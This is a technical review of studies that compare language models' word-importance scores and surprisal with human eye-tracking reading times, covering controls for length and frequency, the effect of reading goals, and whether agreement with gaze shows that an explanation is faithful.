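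Michaelov and Levy used correlations without controlling for word length or frequency, so their result may arise partly because a less trained model's surprisal is a proxy for frequency. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that surprisal is less aligned with word frequency in larger models, and that this alignment peaks early in training and then declines.

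Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading*, did control for length and frequency. They trained five Chinese models of different sizes on the same text and measured how much each one's surprisal improved on the baseline. For total reading time, the improvements in log-likelihood (a measure of how well a regression model fits the data) were:

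| Text | 14 million parameters | 160 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 508 | 396 |
| Encyclopaedic passages | 100 | 100 | 28 |

The figures depend on the amount of data, so only those in the same row are comparable. Surprisal helped in every case, but the largest model was the best of the five for the novel and the worst for the encyclopaedic passages. Resemblance to simple statistics can't fully explain this. In the largest model, this resemblance had fallen from its peak by the same amount for the novel as for the news reports, but the fit to total reading time had fallen by only 3% for the novel and by 24% for the news. Zhu and colleagues suggest that genre may matter, but they had only one novel, so they can't separate its genre from its other features.

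In the test of importance scores, a poor measure of surprisal can leave some of the effect of predictability unexplained, and the regression may then attribute that part to the attention score. Mouratidi and Poesio's control for Llama may have this problem, because Llama 3.1-8B's training data is several thousand times larger than the two billion tokens at which the fit tends to peak. Llama's attention correlates with its surprisal, so the attention score could easily account for some of the effect that the control missed.

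Researchers could reduce the problem by comparing surprisal from several models on part of the data and using the best one for the rest. They could also include the frequency of word pairs, since *Local word statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal* (2021) found that such statistics have a separate effect on reading times. If the importance score no longer improves predictions of fixations once the baseline includes these measures, its earlier success was probably due to predictability.

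### What the usual controls miss

Word length and frequency don't reflect whether readers have already met a name such as "Sherlock Holmes". Surprisal can reflect this only if the language model has the earlier pages as context, so researchers who give the model one sentence at a time would need to add the number of earlier mentions to the baseline.

Word length, frequency and predictability also leave out a word's position in the sentence. Decoders tend to give early words more attention, and readers may spend extra time at the end of a sentence putting its meaning together. Neither effect depends on which word is there. Oh and Schuler included position in their baseline for GPT-2's attention, but Mouratidi and Poesio don't list it among their text features. The previous word also matters, because difficulty with one word often slows reading of the next.

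Some of a property's effect may remain even when the baseline includes it, because researchers measure it imperfectly. Word frequencies counted in large collections of text, for example, only approximate how familiar a word is to a study's readers. Suppose reading times and a model's scores each correlate at .8 with true familiarity and have nothing else in common. If published frequencies correlate with familiarity at .9, controlling for them would still leave a partial correlation of .25 between the readers and the model. That is close to the .30 that remained for BERT on ZuCo after controlling for length.

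Language models also contain information about words that the usual controls omit. In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) predicted reading times from the vectors in each layer of a multilingual model, added to a standard baseline. On Provo, vectors from an early layer reduced the prediction error more than surprisal did for first fixation and gaze duration, while surprisal did better for total reading time. The results varied across the other languages they tested. They attribute the early layers' success to features of words and local structure. An importance score from an early layer may therefore improve on the baseline because it reflects such features, even if they have little to do with how much a word matters to the sentence.

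Controlling for length and frequency can also remove real agreement about which words are important. Names and technical terms are often long and rare, and they often carry a sentence's main information. If readers and a model both give weight to "Astronomical" because it is informative, a regression may attribute their agreement to the word's twelve letters. A score could therefore fail the test even if it reflects a shared emphasis on informative words. Wu and colleagues used a different kind of baseline, an untrained copy of the model, to measure how much agreement arises without any learning.

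*Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) uses a stricter control that would also work for importance scores. It gives every distinct word its own average reading time in the regression model, instead of entering length and frequency. With this control, the test would be whether readers spend more time than usual on a word such as "letter" in the sentences where the language model gives it more weight than usual. The word's length, its frequency and readers' general familiarity with it are the same in every sentence, so they can't produce the agreement. GECO is long enough for this test because many content words recur throughout the novel. In ZuCo's isolated sentences, many content words appear only once, so they can't be compared across sentences.

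## Matching the model's task to the reader's

Which words matter in a text depends on what the reader wants from it. In "She won the medal in 1892", a reader checking for mention of an award needs "medal", while one looking for a date needs "1892". Reading times reflect this purpose, so they are hard to use for judging a model's importance scores unless the model has a similar task. Researchers have tried training models on the readers' task and adding the readers' instructions to the input, with conflicting results.

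### How a goal changes reading

People skip more words when they are looking for something. *Reading Task Classification Using EEG and Eye-Tracking Data* (Hollenstein, Tröndle and colleagues, 2021) reports that readers in ZuCo 1.0 skipped 32% of the words in natural reading and 47% in the relation search. In ZuCo 2.0 the figures were 33% and 45%. Searching also cut the time per sentence by about 42% in ZuCo 1.0, but only 17% in ZuCo 2.0, where people did both tasks in one session.

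The day of recording may have exaggerated the difference in ZuCo 1.0. Its readers saw half of the film reviews on each of two days, with the same task both times. Hollenstein and colleagues trained a classifier to identify from eye movements the day on which a review was read, and its accuracy was only 5 to 10% lower than when separating natural reading from relation search.

In *Bridging Information-Seeking Human Gaze and Machine Reading Comprehension*, Malmaud, Levy and Berzak (2020) tested whether people look more at the words relevant to their goal, which skipping rates don't show. They used an early version of the OneStop corpus, with 269 people. Some saw a question before reading a newspaper paragraph and others only afterwards. Each question has a critical span, the part of the paragraph with the information needed to answer it. People who knew the question spent longer on words inside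 the span than on words outside it, while those who didn't know it spent slightly less time on the words inside. Both groups read the same paragraphs, so word length and frequency can't explain the difference between them.

A reader's goal seems to affect rereading most. In *Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had people read passages from English exams with a question in mind, and asked others to mark the words relevant to the answer. Properties such as word length affected reading times from the first look, whereas relevance mainly affected how often people went back to a word. Total reading time is therefore a better measure than gaze duration for studying the effects of goals. The effect of relevance was weaker in native speakers than in Chinese students reading English, and it disappeared when students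 read without a question.

### The same sentences read for two purposes

For the 48 Wikipedia sentences that appear in both natural reading and the relation search, Brandl and colleagues found in 2022 that the readers' scores from the two tasks correlated at .72. Much of the ranking of words therefore stayed the same when the purpose changed. They also compared both sets of scores with models:

| | Natural reading | Relation search | Fall |
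|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, attention flow | .69 | .62 | .07 |
| RoBERTa, attention flow | .52 | .48 | .04 |
| T5, attention flow | .48 | .45 | .03 |
| E-Z Reader | .57 | .53 | .04 |
| Word rarity | .58 | .49 | .09 |

All the models matched natural reading better than searching for a relation. The models had no information about the relation, so each gave a sentence the same scores for both tasks, and the poorer match for searching comes entirely from changes in how people read. This shows that general properties of words predict searching less well than ordinary reading, but not that BERT would fail to adapt if it had the same goal.

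Some of the fall may be noise. People make fewer fixations when they search, so their averaged scores are probably less reliable. To explain BERT's whole fall, the search scores would have to be about 19% less reliable than the natural reading scores, which is not implausible. Noise also limits what we can conclude from the .72, since even two rounds of natural reading wouldn't correlate perfectly. Splitting the readers in half within each task and comparing the halves' scores would show how much of the difference is due to the goal.

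Everyone did the two tasks on different days and in the same order, so all the readers were doing the same task when they saw the repeated sentences a second time. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking* (Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that people read a text faster and make longer saccades the second time. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the reader's goal from the effects of the day and of repetition. Running the same comparison on the 63 shared sentences in ZuCo 2.0 would at least remove the difference between days.

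### Training models on the readers' tasks

Wu and colleagues gave seven models classification tasks like those of ZuCo's readers. The models learned three sentiment classes from about 5,200 sentences and nine relation classes from 889. The team then measured how well gradient saliency agreed with the readers' fixations in three versions of each model: fine-tuned, with only general pre-training, and untrained with random parameters.

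| | Reviews: fine-tuned | Reviews: pre-trained | Reviews: untrained | Relations: fine-tuned | Relations: pre-trained | Relations: untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | .61 | .55 | .24 | .53 | .51 | .08 |
| BERT-large | .57 | .59 | .22 | .52 | .47 | .07 |
| RoBERTa | .47 | .45 | .04 | .42 | .37 | .04 |
| DistilBERT | .53 | .52 | .21 | .45 | .49 | .09 |
| GPT-2 base | .49 | .40 | .20 | .46 | .37 | .16 |
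| GPT-2 large | .55 | .48 | .19 | .52 | .45 | .16 |
| OPT | .43 | .42 | .15 | .50 | .42 | .14 |

Fine-tuning raised agreement with the readers in 12 of the 14 comparisons. The exceptions were BERT-large on the reviews and DistilBERT on the relations. Wu and colleagues conclude that matching the model's task to the reader's is important.

Fine-tuning, however, increased agreement only slightly, by an average of .03 for the reviews and .05 for the relations, while pre-training added .31 and .33. Most of the agreement therefore came from what the models had learned about language in general. Even the untrained models agreed slightly with readers, probably because adding up token scores tends to give long words higher scores.

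The results also don't show that the match between tasks caused the gains. A pre-trained model has no output for "positive" or "award", so the classification layer added to it would have had random weights. Fine-tuning trained the model on the readers' task but also made its output meaningful. Training it on an unrelated classification task might have helped just as much. Comparing each fine-tuned model with the people who did the other task, sentiment or relation reading, would show whether the match matters.

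The relation task also differed slightly between readers and models. The readers knew which relation to look for and answered yes or no, while the models had to choose among the nine classes. BERT-base chose correctly for only 57.9% of the sentences. For the rest, its saliency scores are for a class it did not choose.

Agreement was lower for relations than for reviews, more likely because of the texts or the way people read them than because the models had more classes to choose from, as Wu and colleagues suggest. Brandl and colleagues' figures show the same pattern for the E-Z Reader and the word-rarity ranking, which have no classes. The E-Z Reader's correlation was .67 for the reviews and .56 for the relations, and word rarity's was .64 and .46.

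More accurate models didn't agree better with readers' fixations. RoBERTa was the most accurate of the seven models on the reviews, at 82.8%, but had the second-lowest agreement. Across all seven, the correlation between accuracy and agreement on the reviews is about −.01.

After fine-tuning, decoders matched readers as well as encoders did on the relation task, with average correlations of .49 and .48 respectively. These decoders are smaller and older than Llama 3.1-8B, but the result suggests that a decoder can do about as well as an encoder when the scoring method doesn't favour early words.

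### Whether the film reviews had a task

The film reviews test task matching well only if people judged sentiment as they read. Brandl and colleagues and Wu and colleagues assume that they did, but *Eyettention II* counts the reviews as natural reading, since its total of 700 natural-reading sentences from ZuCo 1.0 must include them. Few reviews required a rating, but readers may have judged every film in case they were asked for one.

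If people were mostly reading for general understanding, BERT-base's rise from .55 to .61 can't be due to the model and the readers sharing a task. The reviews also differ from the Wikipedia sentences in style and subject, so comparing the two sets doesn't isolate the effect of the readers' goal.

### Why fine-tuning didn't change attention flow

Brandl and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on sentiment and relations, but its attention flow agreed with readers no better afterwards. Both studies tested the base and large versions of BERT:

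| | Attention flow, before → after | Gradient saliency, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, reviews | .63 → .63 | .55 → .61 |
| BERT-base, relations | .61 → .60 | .51 → .53 |
| BERT-large, reviews | .62 → .62 | .59 → .57 |
| BERT-large, relations | .57 → .57 | .47 → .52 |

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For these two models, fine-tuning raised saliency's agreement by an average of only .03. Wu and colleagues found the most consistent gains in GPT-2, which Brandl and colleagues did not test.

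The scoring method could explain the remaining difference. Gradient saliency depends on the output, so it changes when fine-tuning changes the classification layer, even if nothing else in the model changes. Attention flow can change only if the attention weights change, and Brandl and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning barely alters attention before the later layers. A change in the later layers also does not affect flow if the narrowest connection on a path is in another layer.

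The training settings also differed. For the reviews, Brandl and colleagues trained BERT-base with a learning rate of one millionth, a twentieth of Wu and colleagues' rate. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. Brandl and colleagues' model trained for up to 50 passes through the data instead of 10 and reached about the same accuracy, but its attention weights may have changed less during training.

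Zou and colleagues found that attention can reflect a reader's task. They trained BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa to answer the exam questions, and gave each model the passage, the question and a possible answer. They then took the attention each passage word received from the special token that feeds the classifier. This gave 144 weights per word, one from each attention head, which they combined in a regression model to predict reading times on held-out data.

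The predictions correlated with actual reading times at about .3 for untrained models and .5 for pre-trained ones. Fine-tuning raised the correlation further for questions about details, but not for questions about a passage's main idea or purpose. When people read without a question, the fine-tuned models did no better than the pre-trained ones. We would expect this pattern if it matters that the model and the reader share a task.

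Attention in the deep layers followed the words' relevance to the question only after fine-tuning. Averaging all 144 attention weights equally, instead of combining them with a fitted regression, gave a correlation of only .3 for the fine-tuned models. An average could therefore hide a change in a few heads, and attention flow might too. However, the higher correlations come from a regression fitted to reading times, so they don't measure how well the language model's overall ranking of words matches the readers'.

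Zou and colleagues found only a slight advantage for the fine-tuned models among native speakers. ZuCo's readers are all native speakers, so any effect of matching the task may be hard to detect in that corpus, whatever the scoring method.

### Giving the model the reader's question

A model can also receive the reader's goal as part of its input. Mouratidi and Poesio gave BERT and Llama instructions similar to those the readers received, but both models still generally matched natural reading better than relation search. The researchers attribute this to pre-training, which doesn't prepare models to pay attention selectively for a particular goal.

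Their study doesn't show whether the instructions had any effect, because it has no comparison without them. The models may also have been unable to use the instructions. BERT isn't trained to follow instructions, and the Llama model was pre-trained but not instruction-tuned. An instruction-tuned model would be a fairer test of the instructions' effect.

Gruteke Klein and colleagues used OneStop to test how a question affects surprisal. They calculated each word's surprisal from the paragraph alone, then again with the reader's question before the paragraph. One version also included instructions like those the readers had received. Adding the question didn't improve predictions of reading times, even though the readers had seen it too. The team concludes that current language models and people represent the task differently.

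Surprisal may be the wrong measure here, because a question can lower a word's surprisal while raising its reading time. The question "Which prize did she win?" should lower a model's surprisal for "medal", which predicts a shorter reading time. But a person looking for the prize is likely to spend longer on "medal" because it answers the question. The main analysis also used gaze duration and left out skipped words, although a reader's goals affect skipping and rereading. The result is therefore weak evidence about importance scores, which could rise for "medal" when the model receives the question.

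Malmaud and colleagues trained RoBERTa to predict reading times while it learned to answer questions. Its answers improved more with reading times from people who knew the question than with either reading times from people who didn't or manually marked critical spans. Reading times from people who know the question therefore seem to contain useful information about how important each word is, in addition to which part of the paragraph holds the answer.

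### An experiment to settle the question

Researchers could resolve the conflict over fine-tuning without new eye-tracking recordings. They could train one set of models on sentiment and another on relations, using several random seeds and the same learning rate, then compute both attention flow and gradient saliency for each model. If only saliency moved closer to the readers' fixations, the scoring method would explain the conflict. If both did, the earlier difference probably came from the training settings. Comparing each model with both sets of readers would show whether the gain depends on matching the model's task to the reader's.

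OneStop allows a better test of whether a shared goal matters, because different people read the same paragraph with different questions in mind. According to Berzak and colleagues, 180 of its 360 readers saw the question before the paragraph. Each of the 162 paragraphs has three questions, and 20 people read it with each question in mind. Two of the questions are answered by the same or largely overlapping text, and the third by a different part of the paragraph.

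A model could receive the paragraph with question A, then with question B, and researchers could compare each set of importance scores with both groups of readers. Here are some invented correlations:

| | Readers with question A | Readers with question B |
|---|---|---|
| Model with question A | .55 | .45 |
| Model with question B | .44 | .54 |

The advantage of a shared question is the average of the matching pairs minus the average of the others:

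(.55 + .54) ÷ 2 − (.45 + .44) ÷ 2 = .10

Word length, frequency and position are the same in every cell, so they can't create this advantage on their own. If fine-tuning raised all four correlations equally, the advantage would still be .10, and the model would have become more like readers in general. A larger advantage would mean the model had become better at weighting the words that matter for a particular question.

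Recent work with OneStop has mostly tried to infer readers' goals from their eye movements. *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* (2024) is about distinguishing information seeking from ordinary reading, and *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) is about recovering the question the reader had in mind.

A newer corpus, OneStopL2, would allow the same experiment with people reading English as a second language. *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (2026) describes 278 such readers, 124 of whom saw the question first. If Zou and colleagues are right that goals affect learners' reading more than native speakers', the advantage of a shared question should also be larger for learners.

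## Whether agreement with readers makes an explanation correct

Suppose a model's importance scores match reading times well, even after controls for word length and frequency. It is tempting to conclude that the scores explain the model's answers. In 2022, Brandl and colleagues called gaze data a promising way to evaluate the faithfulness of models, although one of their own experiments suggests otherwise. The conclusion depends on an argument with three premises:

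1. The method gives higher scores to words that readers look at for longer.
2. Readers look longer at the words they use to reach an answer.
3. The model uses the same words as the readers.
4. Therefore, the method gives higher scores to the words the model uses.

The third premise is the hardest to justify, because explanation methods are meant to find out which words a model uses. It is false, for example, for the film-review model that relies on a director's name, where reading times could favour a method that highlights "delightful" instead. *CAuSE* (2025), which describes a system for explaining classifiers, gives real examples in which more faithful explanations matched human-written ones less well, because a classifier may not decide as a person would.

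The argument also needs strong correlations at each step. If a method's scores correlate with reading times at *a*, and reading times correlate with the words' true influence on the model at *b*, the correlation between the scores and the influence can lie anywhere in the range

*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

With *a* = .61 and *b* = .5, the correlation can range from −.38 to .99. For the same *a*, *b* would have to be above .79 to guarantee a positive correlation.

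According to *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness, unlike plausibility, can be evaluated without human judgement. But no single test establishes that an explanation is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests that make different assumptions and whose conclusions vary between tasks and models.

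### Feeding a model the most important words first

Brandl and colleagues ran one such test, called input reduction, in their 2022 study of ZuCo. They fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews or relations, then gave it each sentence a little at a time, starting with the highest-scoring word. After each addition, they recorded the probability BERT assigned to the correct label. If the scores identify the words BERT's classification depends on, the probability rises early and the area under the probability curve is large.

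Here are some invented probabilities of the label "award" for "She won the medal in 1892":

| Words given | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' order: medal, 1892, won, she, the, in | .60 | .60 | .90 | .92 | .94 | .95 | .82 |
| Another order: medal, won, 1892, she, the, in | .60 | .90 | .90 | .92 | .94 | .95 | .87 |

The second order does better because it adds "won" before "1892", which tells BERT nothing about an award.

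In the actual experiment, the best orders came from two small networks trained from scratch on the same tasks, a CNN and a self-attention network. Brandl and colleagues scored the words for these networks with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Both did better than the attention flow of any transformer, yet their scores agreed with readers much less:

| Scores | Correlation with readers, reviews | Correlation with readers, relations |
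|---|---|---|
| BERT, attention flow | .63 | .61 |
| Small self-attention network, LRP | .43 | .36 |
| CNN, LRP | .26 | .18 |

The CNN's correlations are low even though Brandl and colleagues chose one of its LRP settings to maximise agreement with readers. BERT's attention flow matched reading times more than twice as well, but a much simpler network was better at finding the words BERT needed. In this experiment, choosing the method that agreed best with readers would have meant choosing one that was worse at finding those words.

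The readers' own fixations gave mixed results. For film reviews, adding words in order of reading time worked about as well as using the order from the E-Z Reader, which has no information about the task. For relations, only the two small networks gave a better order than reading times, and every transformer's attention flow gave a worse one. This supports the third premise to some extent when people are looking for something specific. But attention flow correlated with those reading times at .61 and still did worse, so it must have missed much of what made them useful to BERT.

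Input reduction has its own weaknesses as a test of faithfulness. It tracks the correct label, but BERT mislabelled about a fifth to a quarter of the sentences in its classification tests. For those sentences, the test favours words that support the correct label over words that explain the label BERT gave. The test also gives BERT sentence fragments, and BERT may respond to them unusually because it was fine-tuned on complete sentences.

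### Concentrated and spread-out scores

Brandl and colleagues link the small networks' success to how strongly they concentrate their scores on a few words. They measured this by entropy. If the scores in a sentence add up to 1, their entropy is

− the sum over all words of [score × log₂(score)]

The readers' averaged shares for the medal sentence have an entropy of 2.02 bits. Six equal shares would have 2.58 bits, the maximum for six words. The readers' entropy is about what four equally weighted words would have, since 2 to the power of 2.02 is about 4.

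| | Entropy, reviews | Entropy, relations | Equivalent number of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 4.09 | 4.09 | 17 |
| Attention flow, three transformers | 3.57–3.61 | 3.54–3.63 | 12 |
| Readers | 3.44 | 3.38 | 11 |
| CNN, LRP | 2.93 | 2.98 | 8 |
| Small self-attention network, LRP | 2.16 | 1.81 | 4 |

Readers spread their time across the words almost as widely as attention flow spreads its scores. Brandl and colleagues suggest that readers solve these tasks inefficiently because ordinary reading habits still guide their eyes. For example, someone looking for a mention of an award also has to read the rest of the sentence.

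They conclude that lower-entropy scores are more faithful, but low entropy can't be the cause of the small networks' success, because input reduction uses only how the words rank by importance. Squaring the readers' shares and rescaling them lowers the entropy from 2.02 bits to 1.71 without changing the ranking, so the test result would be identical.

A more likely cause is that the small networks learned only the task, a difference Brandl and colleagues also mention. The scoring method may matter too, since LRP explains a particular label and attention flow doesn't. Applying LRP to the fine-tuned BERT in the same experiment would help separate the two explanations.

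### Webcam gaze in place of marked words

Researchers often judge explanation methods against rationales, the words that human annotators mark as the reason for an answer. In 2024, Brandl and colleagues tested whether cheap gaze recordings could replace these rationales. In *WebQAmGaze*, Ribeiro, Brandl and colleagues (2023) had used ordinary webcams to record the gaze of 600 people reading in English, German, Spanish or Turkish. For some texts, participants saw a question first and pressed a key when they found the answer. The texts came from a question-answering dataset in which people had already marked the answers, and these answers served as the rationales.

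The software's developers reported an average error of about 4 degrees of visual angle, twice the width of the region of sharp vision. At a normal distance from the screen, that is about 4 centimetres, enough to assign a fixation to the wrong word or line. Averaging over participants helps. For most of the texts that people had also read in a laboratory, the two sets of reading times correlated above .5.

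Brandl and colleagues used the question-first recordings of 126 people reading English, 51 reading Spanish and 19 reading German. Relative fixation durations identified the marked answers with average AUCs of about .59 to .73. German had the highest AUC, but it also had the most accurate recordings and the shortest answers, so the language itself may not explain the result. For some of the English texts, 19 unpaid volunteers produced better recordings than the paid online workers, and the volunteers' median AUCs were .77 to .81.

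The researchers then fine-tuned four multilingual encoders (mBERT, the smaller distil-mBERT, and two sizes of XLM-R) to answer the questions. LRP identified the marked answers with AUCs of .67 to .96, depending on the model and language, while attention and rollout mostly scored below .65. An explanation that matched these readers' gaze perfectly would therefore have located the answer less accurately than most of the LRP explanations did.

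Human fixations partly reflect how people search for an answer. People read through the text before the answer and may stop once they find it, so earlier words get reading time just because they come first. In English, fixations were a less accurate guide to the answer's location the later it appeared in the text. There is no reason to expect a trained model to give words weight just because they come before the answer.

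### Whether gaze and rationales rank methods alike

Gaze can replace rationales if it leads to the same choice of explanation method, even if it doesn't locate answers well. Brandl and colleagues ranked five methods by their agreement with rationales and again by their agreement with gaze. They did this for four models in three languages, which gave 12 pairs of rankings. Nine pairs showed significant correlations, from .52 to .97.

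These figures can't come from two rankings of five methods, because without ties such a correlation is always a multiple of .1, and only a perfect 1 would be significant by the usual two-sided test. The researchers trained every model three times with different random seeds, so they probably pooled 15 scores, for which the significance threshold is about .52. Runs of the same model are not independent, so the evidence for similar rankings is weaker than the *p*-values imply.

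Explanation methods ranked less consistently by agreement with gaze than by agreement with rationales, but the two rankings were broadly similar for mBERT, distil-mBERT and the smaller XLM-R. Judged against rationales, gradient-based methods, including LRP, generally did better than attention. For the larger XLM-R, first-layer attention tended to rank highest by both standards.

First-layer attention tended to rank higher when methods were compared with gaze than with rationales. This is a serious bias if the aim is to find a faithful method, because a developer who relied on gaze might choose first-layer attention, which describes only the model's first step, over LRP, which covers the whole computation.

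Even identical rankings would show only that gaze can replace rationales, which also test plausibility. The study also left out questions that a model answered badly. On the rest, the model and the annotators had chosen much the same words as the answer, so the third premise was more likely to hold than usual. The results may not apply to wrong answers, which are often the ones a developer most wants to explain.

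### Different words for the same judgement

The words people look at most can also differ from the words they give as reasons for their judgments. De Langis and Kang found in *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles* (2023) that readers often spent little time on the words that annotators considered polite. In "Thank you for your kind comment", annotators highlighted "thank you", but readers looked more at "your kind comment". "Thank you" is short and familiar, so people can recognise it as polite without looking at it for long.

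The study tracked the eye movements of 20 people reading 90 tweets, film reviews and forum posts. Before each group of ten texts, de Langis and Kang told participants that all ten would be, for example, polite. Two were the opposite, and the researchers expected the surprise to draw readers' eyes to the words that carried the style. They compared looking times with the annotators' highlights and with integrated gradients from a BERT model that classified style.

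The researchers divided each text into small areas, usually a content word with its neighbouring function words, and marked an area as important for a method if its score was above the median. When gaze was compared with each of the other two methods, 26 to 31% of the areas marked by either were marked by both. Only 5 to 6% of the areas marked by any of the three methods were marked by all three.

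These overlaps don't support De Langis and Kang's description of gaze as a bridge between the human and machine perspectives. If each method marked half the areas at random, two methods would share 33% of the areas that at least one of them marked, and three would share 14%. The correlations between the scores were also mostly close to 0.

Much of the difference may come from what looking time measures. In their appendix, de Langis and Kang report a regression model of the time readers spent on each area of the text. The effect of an unexpected style was 2.4 times its standard error, while the effect of the area's length was 31.9 times its own. The unexpected style did affect reading, but looking times mostly reflected other properties of the text.

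This result is a problem for the second premise. People could judge a text as polite because of "thank you" while spending most of their time looking at other words. Their gaze would then be a poor guide to why they made that judgement, and a worse guide to why a model made its own.

### Are models right more often when they match readers?

If models succeed by using the words that readers use, their importance scores should match gaze more closely when they answer correctly. *Interpreting Reading and Writing Process of Neural Models using Eye-gaze Information* (Ikhwantri, 2024) tested this with LSTMs, CNNs and transformers on four tasks, three from ZuCo and one using the film plots of Sood and colleagues. Ikhwantri scored word importance with gradients, integrated gradients and attention. For the two classification tasks, he also used input perturbation, which measures the effect of changing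 the input.

For each combination of network and method, Ikhwantri measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between importance scores and first fixation durations, then compared correct predictions with wrong ones. Counting from the published averages:

| Task | Combinations tested | Closer to gaze when correct |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 12 | 4 |
| Relations | 12 | 5 |
| Finding an answer in a text | 9 | 2 |
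| Multiple-choice questions on film plots | 9 | 0 |

The scores were closer to human gaze for correct predictions than for incorrect ones in only 11 of the 42 combinations. Six of those differences were statistically significant, four for LSTMs. The tests used 32 to 55 texts per task, so they could easily have missed small effects, but there is no sign of a general link between similarity to gaze and correct predictions. Sood and colleagues had found no such link for XLNet either.

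Ikhwantri, arguing that averages can hide a pattern, also ranked the texts by how closely word importance matched gaze and tracked accuracy across the ranking. This revealed a few more cases in which close matches went with correct answers, but the results still depended on the task, the network and the method.

The question-answering results also contain a striking example of high agreement with a poor explanation. Ikhwantri compared the average score of words inside the correct answer with that of other words:

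| | Inside the answer | Outside | Divergence from gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' first fixations | .071 | .059 | – |
| BERT, attention | .061 | .060 | .30 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | .129 | .051 | .89 |
| BERT, gradients | .135 | .048 | .78 |

Attention is by far the closest to human gaze, but it gives the words of the answer almost no extra weight. Gradients give them nearly three times as much weight as other words. Attention probably matches gaze well because it is spread evenly over the text, and first fixations are fairly even too. A method can therefore agree with readers on this measure without identifying which words are important.

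### Changing agreement without changing accuracy

A more direct test of the link between agreement and performance is to change one and see whether the other changes. Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, with vision-language models that answer questions about charts and other images. They used records of where people had looked to train a model to reason step by step and name a location in the image at each step. They then repeated the training with the gaze records shuffled between images.

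| Training | Agreement with gaze (bits per fixation) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every fixation, correct image | 1.04 | 55.9% |
| Every fixation, shuffled | .01 | 55.8% |
| No gaze | .71 | 64.2% |
| Gaze as an optional guide | .84 | 65.3% |

Shuffling removed almost all agreement with people but barely changed accuracy. The model trained without gaze was much more accurate than the one trained on every fixation, though it agreed less with people. It worked best to use gaze only as a guide to where the evidence might be. After further training without gaze, the model guided this way was no more accurate than the one that had never used gaze, but its statements more often matched the locations it named.

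The study is about images and measures agreement using the locations a model names, not its internal attention, so it doesn't test whether attention or gradients explain a language model. It does show that the locations a model names can become much more or less like people's without the model getting better or worse at the task.

### The case for using gaze

Gaze can still be useful for evaluating explanations. People have to understand an explanation to use it, so plausibility is worth measuring, and gaze has some advantages over asking annotators for rationales. Brandl and colleagues note that rationales take time to collect and can depend on the instructions and the annotators. Gaze needs no separate marking step because participants just do the task. Laboratory recordings cost at least as much as rationales, but webcams are much cheaper.

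A rationale marks where the answer is in a text, but gaze can also indicate whether people struggled to find it. Ribeiro and colleagues found that people who looked longer at the relevant part of a text were more likely to answer correctly. In the 2024 study, longer reading times for the whole text went with more wrong answers, and the correlation between reading time and accuracy ranged from −.23 for English to −.54 for German.

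Comparing models with human gaze may be most useful where people disagree about the right answer. In *Eyes Don't Lie*, Alacam, Hoeken and Zarrieß recorded annotators' gaze as they rated hate speech, then compared it with the annotators' own explanations and the rationales of hate-speech models. Alacam and colleagues (2025) found in a later study, *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze*, that eye movements give useful indications of an annotator's personal judgement and uncertainty, neither of which the annotator might report without being asked.

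Brandl and colleagues conclude that webcam gaze can't yet fully replace good rationales, but is useful when collecting them isn't feasible. That is reasonable for plausibility, but to test faithfulness, researchers still need to change the input and observe the output. Ikhwantri combined gaze data with this kind of test by deleting the words people had looked at most from a text before a model summarised it. The deletions could affect the summaries when the model wrote freely, but not when it received the preceding words of a reference summary at each step.

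Testing for faithfulness first also makes a comparison with gaze more informative. If deletion tests show that a method correctly identifies what a model uses, low agreement with readers is a finding about the model. It could reveal the film-review classifier's reliance on the director's name, for example. But it wouldn't always indicate a fault, since the small networks in the input reduction experiment found useful words that readers spent little time on. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* cites Lipton's warning that explanations optimised to seem plausible can hide flawed decisions. Choosing a method because it matches gaze carries the same risk.
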